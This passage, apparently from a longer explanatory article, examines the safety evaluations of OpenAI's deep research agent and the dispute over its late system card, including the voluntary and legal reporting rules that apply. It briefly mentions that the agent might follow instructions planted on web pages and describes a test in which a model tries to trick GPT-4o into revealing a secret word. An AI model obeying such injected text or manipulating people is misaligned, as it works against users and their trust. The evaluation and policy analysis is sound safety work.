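OpenAI rated deep research Medium for biology because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Several tests indicated that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices do the same, which would count as High, and OpenAI expected them to reach that level in the near future. Outside experts who had used deep research a little thought it would not fully enable the average novice. OpenAI believed the model could give no meaningful help with nuclear and radiological weapons, but its tests used no classified information.

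The full o3 model came out in April 2025, and OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* rated it below High in every category. Three months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology as a precaution, saying it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It reasoned that a series of small improvements, none alarming on its own, could together push a model past the High threshold. OpenAI took the same approach to the reasoning version of GPT-5 in its *GPT-5 System Card*.

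The best direct evidence on novices comes from a trial that began about four months after the forecast. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety classifiers turned off. Both groups worked on tasks relevant to biosecurity in a real laboratory for eight weeks, without human guidance.

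Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

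So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result counts against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but a moderate benefit remains possible.

AI helped novices much more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. OpenAI's biology tests were closer to this kind of work, such as answering questions and writing code, so they may measure what a model knows better than what a beginner can do with its help in a laboratory.

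OpenAI's forecast was therefore right about its own ratings, since the first High rating came within five months. It is much less certain whether novices could do more by then. The trial can't answer that question for later models either. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI still rates its newest models High for biology, not Critical. The research group SecureBio tested one of them before release, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable but not a distinct step change from earlier models.

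### Autonomy and persuasion

The autonomy rating covers whether a model could acquire resources, copy itself or speed up AI research. OpenAI based the Medium rating mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that a model must fix without seeing the tests its solution has to pass. Deep research solved 68%, about 20 points more than o1. The benchmark is public, but the score was the same with and without browsing, so the agent probably wasn't looking up the answers.

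Deep research did far worse on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning contests from Kaggle, earning at least a bronze medal in 11% of them. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model lacked the open-ended research ability that a High rating requires. The score is hard to compare with other models' scores because OpenAI ran deep research with different supporting software.

In a third test, the model had to reproduce code changes that OpenAI's engineers had made, and it beat o1 by about 30 points. OpenAI ran this test only without browsing because it worried that the agent might leak the company's code onto the internet. The tasks described the required change, so they did not test whether the model could decide what to research.

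OpenAI tested persuasion using posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Human judges rated replies from models and from people. A reply from deep research had roughly an 80–90% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen human one, about the same as OpenAI's other models. Deep research did worse than o3-mini in a conversational game where one model tries to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word, winning 24% of the time compared with 62% for o3-mini.

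OpenAI argued that deep research was badly suited to mass persuasion because it is slow and expensive to run, its users get a limited number of queries, and its answers are long. Anyone who wanted to flood a social network would choose a cheaper, faster model. This is a good argument about bulk campaigns, but it is weaker for a campaign aimed at a few important people, where one well-researched letter might be enough. It also depends on prices and usage limits, and OpenAI raised the limits within three months of launch.

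OpenAI said in the card that it was rethinking how to assess persuasion, because real influence campaigns depend on repeated exposure and distribution as well as good arguments. In the April revision of its Preparedness Framework, it removed persuasion and left the problem to its usage rules and misuse investigations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called the company's reasons "entirely unpersuasive". He pointed to the old definition of Critical, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and argued that OpenAI was still responsible for that risk even if society also had to respond.

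## Why the system card came late, and the dispute over it

OpenAI published the system card 23 days after deep research reached its first users. The missing card stood out because OpenAI had released o3-mini with one only two days before it launched deep research. The main events, all in 2025, were as follows.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 31 January | released o3-mini with a system card |
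| 2 February | launched deep research for Pro users without a system card |
| 3 February | added a note to the launch post, giving a Medium rating and promising a card |
| 5 February | extended access to Pro users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area |
| 25 February | gave Plus users access and published the card |

The original launch post gave no safety results. OpenAI promised "even more rigorous testing" over the coming weeks and months, and expected to give Plus users access in about a month if the safety checks kept meeting its release standards. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024, found this too vague to interpret. He couldn't tell whether OpenAI had run only automated tests so far and left red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, for later. He also couldn't tell whether OpenAI would stop the release if later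 tests led to a High rating.

### What OpenAI had tested and what it had published

OpenAI partly answered Brundage's question in its note of 3 February. It wrote that it had tested the early version of o3 behind the agent, reviewed the results, rated the model Medium and run extra tests on the risks of browsing. On the card's web page, OpenAI later said it did this work before the Pro launch. That is the company's own account, but the rating appeared one day after the launch, too soon for OpenAI to have started testing only then.

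OpenAI hadn't finished all the work by 2 February, though. Before the Plus release, it did more "human probing and automated testing for select risks". The page doesn't identify those risks or separate the earlier results from the later ones. Unfinished tests may explain part of the delay, but not why OpenAI held back the category ratings, which it presumably had when it announced the overall rating.

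OpenAI had also rated o3-mini Medium overall, with Medium in three categories and Low for cybersecurity. Readers of the 3 February note could easily have assumed the same ratings for deep research. They did not learn until 25 February that the agent had reached Medium for cybersecurity and that OpenAI thought its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.

Users also had to wait for the prompt injection results, which mattered to them more directly. Pro users were already uploading files to the agent. The launch post listed false statements and poor calibration among the agent's limitations, but did not mention that it might follow instructions on a web page.

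### Whether Pro users counted as the public

Mowshowitz asked OpenAI for an explanation and received the same statement that appeared in the note. He also reported that, as OpenAI understood its obligations, it would test a model under the Preparedness Framework before any release, even a limited one, but would have to publish safety information only when the model reached Plus users, free users or developers using the API. A launch confined to Pro users would not require publication. OpenAI's public note calls the launch a "limited release" and ties the card to Plus access without stating a general rule, so the evidence for the rule is Mowshowitz's account.

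The note gives no reason for launching before the card was ready. Mowshowitz had the impression that OpenAI had hurried to draw attention away from DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January, but he stressed that nothing confirmed this.

The critics mainly objected that a price is not much of a restriction. Mowshowitz pointed out that anyone could pay 200 dollars, and that anyone who ran out of queries could open another account. Brundage agreed that releasing products in stages is valuable, but wrote that this doesn't mean "anything goes as long as it's 200/month". A Pro subscriber could also do more with the agent than a Plus subscriber, because the Pro allowance was much larger. The price therefore limited how many people had access, but put no tighter limit on what each of them could do.

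Mowshowitz saw a better case for distinguishing the API from the chat interface. A developer with API access can run a model automatically and in bulk, which is hard to do by typing into ChatGPT. Deep research wasn't available through the API at launch, so the release was limited in one important way even by his distinction.

He also had some sympathy for the view that a slow agent with limited queries was mostly harmless, but a query limit does little to stop someone who needs only a few good reports. Low risk is also a reason to allow the launch, but it doesn't justify withholding results that already existed.

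Mowshowitz was more worried about the precedent. OpenAI had published late under the competitive pressure of early 2025, and he expected it to do worse when the pressure and the stakes were higher. He also noted that OpenAI seemed not to have used deep research when it tested o3-mini, although both became available to users within two days. He thought OpenAI should use the agent in the safety tests of every later model.

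### The White House and Seoul commitments

Mowshowitz called the launch "strongly against the spirit" of two voluntary agreements that OpenAI had joined. Both cover public reporting but set no date for it.

The earlier agreement is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Companies that joined it promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the model's safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and adversarial testing results. Only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" are in scope. The document's examples of that frontier are 2023 models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the version of o3 behind deep research was clearly ahead of those. If the frontier moves as new models come out, the case that deep research was in scope is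 less certain but still good, since OpenAI was advertising record scores.

The agreement doesn't define a public release, so OpenAI could argue that a launch for Pro users alone wasn't one. But nothing in the document supports treating two paid tiers of the same product differently. It says the reports are meant to help users understand the capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, which applies equally to Pro users. The introduction also describes a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public, and counts publishing test results as part of that duty. This passage is the best support for Mowshowitz's reading, although it isn't one of the numbered commitments.

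OpenAI was also among the 16 companies that joined the Seoul agreement in May 2024. The policy archive AGORA keeps a copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models and systems before deploying them, to report capabilities and limitations publicly, and to be transparent about how they carried out the risk assessments. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

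The Seoul agreement's only fixed deadline required each company to publish a general safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The agreement also says when companies must assess risks, and OpenAI says it met that requirement. Critics could not point to a publication deadline that OpenAI had missed, so Mowshowitz was right to appeal to the spirit of the commitments.

### Other late and missing reports

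Google faced a similar dispute after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for this kind of report. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) said the omission appeared to violate the White House and Seoul commitments, and listed deep research's late card as an earlier example of the same problem. Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

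Google's card came out three weeks after the model's release, about as late as OpenAI's. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that it was six pages long and that one governance expert had called it "meager". A longer report followed in late June. Google had described the March release as a preview and promised the detailed report for the final version. As with OpenAI's Pro launch, people outside the company could use the model while the company treated the release as incomplete.

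In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter about Google's delay. They asked the company to define deployment as when a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish safety reports on a set timeline. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. Under the lawmakers' definition, a company could not postpone a report by calling a release a preview. The definition would cover OpenAI's release only if "publicly accessible" included a product that anyone could buy for 200 dollars.

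OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no safety report at all on GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. It told the press that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. This fits the White House agreement, which covers only models above the current frontier, but it fits less well with the rule Mowshowitz reported in February, since developers could use GPT-4.1 through the API. OpenAI couldn't have given this reason for deep research, which ran on a version of its most advanced model.

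OpenAI published the system card for ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, the day it announced the product. The card included the precautionary High rating for biology, so users had the most important safety finding from the start. The timing shows that OpenAI could finish a long safety report by launch, but one case doesn't establish that the company had given up its distinction between Pro and other users.

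Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Nolan and Kahn that such failures were disappointing because the companies had volunteered for these duties. He argued that lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements that companies couldn't avoid if the companies kept failing. California and the European Union have since set rules that include deadlines.

### California's deadline

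California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) had announced. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. Developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information meets the requirement.

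Under the law, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Pro subscribers are third parties, and they were paying to use deep research, not to evaluate it. The law has no exception for expensive subscriptions or small numbers of users. For a covered model, OpenAI would have needed to publish on 2 February. The next day's short note would have been late, and it also lacked the required summaries.

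It is much less clear whether the law would cover the model behind deep research. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. OpenAI hasn't published the total for o3. If it was below the threshold, SB 53 would not have required a transparency report at all, however capable the model was.

Even for a covered model, the risk summaries that SB 53 requires concern catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI could meet the deadline without publishing its results on hallucinations, privacy or ordinary prompt injection. Those results would have been useful to Pro users in February 2025, but the law lets the company decide when to publish them.

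### The European deadline

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models and sets stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties began on 2 August 2025 and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other suitable methods.

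The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to give the EU's AI Office a full report on the model and its risks by the time it places the model on the market. The AI Office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it thinks the developer is acting in good faith. Even then, the developer must immediately send an interim report that justifies the release.

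A Pro launch would almost certainly count as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this in the Act as the first time a developer makes a model available in the Union. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples, which include building a model into a chatbot with a web interface. It makes no difference whether users pay.

The EU rules also cover more models than California's. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter named o3 as a model to which these duties apply. Treating deep research as a modified version of an existing model wouldn't have helped OpenAI much either. A developer that makes a material change to a model, such as giving it new tools, must finish an updated risk assessment and report before releasing the changed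 version.

Deep research reached Pro users in the EU on 5 February 2025, and OpenAI published the card on 25 February, 14 business days later. If the code had applied, a full report delivered that day would have been just within the longest permitted delay. OpenAI would still have needed the AI Office's acceptance and an interim report at the start. Its note of 3 February would not have been enough for the interim report, because it was a single paragraph with no test results.

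However, these deadlines apply to reports that developers can send privately to the AI Office. The code requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and sets no date for it. A company could therefore give the regulator a complete report on launch day while its users waited another three weeks to read about the risks.
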